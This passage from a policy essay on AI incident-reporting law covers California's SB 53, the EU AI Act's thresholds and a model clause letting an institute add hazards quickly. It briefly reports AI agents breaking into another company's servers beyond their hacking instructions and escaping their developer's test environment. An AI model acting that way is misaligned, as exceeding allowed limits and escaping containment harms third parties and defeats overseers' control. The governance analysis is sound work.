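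Under this clause, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody would first have to prove an injury, find a hostile human or decide whether the case concerned safety or security. The list includes the model that helps with a pathogen, and staff spend a share of their time on the fraud detector.

The measure of success is the weakest part. It counts groundless warnings because an institute could otherwise score well by warning about everything. But it isn't always possible to tell whether a warning was groundless or a developer fixed the problem in time. The figures would also mean little in a year with only two serious events.

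### When the list goes out of date

One objection is that any list will become outdated. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", initially defined as those capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. The Institute for Law & AI notes that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, while the controls became less and less effective. It calls this "governance misspecification", in which legislators regulate a proxy, such as a computer's speed, that becomes a poorer measure of their real concern over time. The training thresholds in the EU, California and New York could fail in the same way if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

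The problem with SB 53 was instead its high threshold for reporting. Legislators had foreseen the hazard. Ten months after Newsom signed the law, agents attacked a computer system without human direction and escaped their developer's test environment, both of which were on the law's list of three hazards. But the law made most reports depend on death, injury or enormous damage, and legislators could have fixed that by lowering the threshold, not by listing more hazards.

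California's own review may not correct this. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it has no such duty for "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". A review has to cover the events that trigger a report as well as the companies that must make one, which is why the minister in the model clause reviews both.

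The definition in the EU AI Act partly updates itself, because the bar for "high-impact capabilities" rises as the best models improve. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028, when newer models have overtaken it. The fixed threshold for training compute helps keep such a model under the Act.

A yearly review could still be too slow. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote New York's and Illinois's AI laws asked companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. The institute's six-month power is meant for such gaps. For example, the list leaves out a model that miscalculates the chlorine dose at a waterworks without breaking any instruction. The institute could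 add that hazard immediately, and the minister would later decide whether to keep it.

Unelected staff could use this power to widen their own authority over companies. The time limit and published reasons reduce that risk but don't remove it. In the United States, Congress would also have to write the power into law very clearly. Garcia and Tursman explain that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision greatly weakened federal agencies' authority to interpret the terms in their statutes.

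Companies would probably argue most about "the limits set by the developer or user". KQED reports that OpenAI's models were told to hack, but were not told to break into another company's servers. If a developer never wrote down what its agents must not do, it could claim that the agents had broken no limit. The institute would need to make developers state the limits before each test.
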